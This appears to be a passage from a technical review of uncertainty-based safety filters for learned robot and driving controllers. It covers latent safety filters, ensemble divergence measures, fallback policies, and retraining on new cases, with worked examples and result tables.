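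Lee and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, with disturbances such as a sudden change in the system's mass, and on a simulated one-fifth-scale car that steered from camera images at 5 metres per second. When an unfamiliar obstacle appeared, the policy handed over control in time to avoid it, but they report that uncertainty in the car simulator rose "far later than would be ideal". In the pole task, larger objects raised uncertainty more, and with colour images the uncertainty was extremely sensitive to the object's colour. Size and colour affect how unusual an image looks but may have little to do with danger.

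### Looking ahead to intervene in time

A monitor that checks only the current decision can raise its alarm too late, when no safe action remains. Lee and colleagues suggest predicting how uncertainty will develop, and Seo and colleagues do this with a latent safety filter. The filter checks each proposed action using a world model's compressed encoding of the scene, called the latent state, and replaces unsafe actions with those of a fallback policy.

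The filter treats a state as a failure if a classifier recognises known danger there, or if the prediction leading to it was too uncertain. With ℓ for the classifier's safety margin, u for uncertainty, ε for its threshold and κ for a scaling factor, the combined margin is

$$m=\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}.$$

The margin is negative in either kind of failure. The filter's safety value V is the lowest margin that lies ahead if the fallback policy does as well as possible:

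$$V(z)=\min\Big\{m(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where z is the current latent state and z′ the next one. Suppose the proposed action leads to a state with margin 3, but every action from there leads to a state with margin −1. The value after the proposed action is min(3, −1) = −1, so the filter rejects it now. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would accept it.

To measure u, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble to predict the next latent state, and use the Jensen–Rényi divergence between the models' predictions. For one output and two models that predict the same variance σ² and averages that differ by Δ, it equals

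$$\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}.$$

A difference of 1 metre gives a score of 0.12 if σ is 1 metre and 0.69 if σ is 10 centimetres. As with Qin and colleagues' divergence, the score depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the predicted noise, but here it never exceeds 0.69. That limit makes it suitable for a threshold, but it would give almost no gradient at large disagreements.

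They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also uncertain predictions (Jensen–Rényi) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also uncertain predictions (variance of model averages) | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

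Adding uncertainty halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but one attempt in five still failed. The variance of the models' average predictions is a sensible default for a training penalty, but it worked poorly as a filter because it left so many attempts unfinished.

Their calibration permits frequent interventions. For this task, it sets the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of ordinary runs exceed it in at most 5% of their steps. At 10 decisions a second, that would allow up to 1,800 interventions an hour. A stricter rule based on each run's highest uncertainty gave thresholds that missed too many unfamiliar situations.

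Cao and Bansal's filter uses the observed prediction error instead. It draws a region around the predicted next latent state, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value inside it. For example, the radius might start at the 80th percentile of past errors. With their settings, an error larger than the radius raises it to the 84th percentile, and a smaller error lowers it to the 79th. A maximum radius keeps very unrealistic states out of the region.

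The researchers compared their filter with three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were out of date, theirs rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 17 for Seo and colleagues' filter, but this was within the robot's limit of 67. The method still needs some visible error before it becomes more cautious, so it can't anticipate a hazard it hasn't yet met, such as the first patch of ice.

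### When the fallback is unsafe

Braking is a safe fallback for a car only if the car can stop without causing a collision. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars would need to start at least 45 metres apart to avoid a crash. Hard braking may also be rare in the recordings, which would make the model's predictions about it unreliable.

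*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) includes the fallback in its definition of a safe action. In its simulated maze, actions push a ball, and an action is a hazard if the ball touches something during the action or while braking afterwards. If the ball starts in a state from which it can brake without touching anything, refusing hazards and braking instead keeps it safe. On a motorway, the same test would also have to account for the cars behind.

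They also measured what this safety costs. They set three filters to accept about 2% of hazards and recorded how many safe actions each refused. The filters differ in the image encoding they use:

| Encoding | Safe actions refused | Hazards from a movable block accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| The same kind of model, also trained to predict safety | 31.8% | 11.6% |
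| A separate encoder trained only to predict safety | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The planner's encoding didn't retain the block's position, even though the block was visible in the images. The filter using that encoding therefore refused many safe actions and still missed many hazards from the block. When the three filters controlled the planner, it reached 39%, 32% and 72% of reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. The last filter used a slightly different classifier in that test. The results come from one maze, but they give a good reason to check whether an encoding retains the hazards a filter has to detect, and to report the miss rate for each kind of hazard separately.

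Seo and colleagues also check the fallback action, and if it is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. This works for an arm holding a wooden block, but a car on a motorway can't simply halt. The car's builder needs another fallback that doesn't depend on the failing model, such as slowing gradually in the lane, and has to test it at different speeds and distances from other vehicles.

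Returning control to the original policy can also fail. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, the fallback sometimes prevented an accident but left the arm in a position from which the original policy couldn't finish the task. A driving policy that takes back control at 20 kilometres per hour in fast traffic might have the same problem, so the builder should test the return of control as well as the handover to the fallback.

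### Retraining on the new cases

Filos and colleagues' adaptive version, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert when the variance of the plan's scores exceeds a threshold. It adds the expert's plan to its data and updates the models immediately. On the hardest test roads, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond at once, whereas a person would need time to understand the situation. A real car would need a fallback until the person was ready to drive.

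Setting the threshold to achieve a chosen rate of missed failures takes many examples of failure, because even a threshold that catches all of 50 crashes could still miss about 6% of future ones. The threshold may also trigger far too many false alarms, in which case no threshold will work until the uncertainty measure is improved.

Updating on new cases alone can make a network forget old ones, and Filos and colleagues say that AdaRIP has this weakness. For a system like MPUR, adding the new recordings to the old ones and retraining offline is safer. The recordings should start several seconds before each alarm, since the mistake that led to it may have come earlier.

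The dynamics model and the policy need to be retrained together. If the builder retrains only the dynamics model, its uncertainty about the new situations falls and the alarm stops, even though the policy still handles them badly. The alarm threshold and the normal level of uncertainty also need to be recalculated, and the new policy has to pass the original tests before it replaces the old one.
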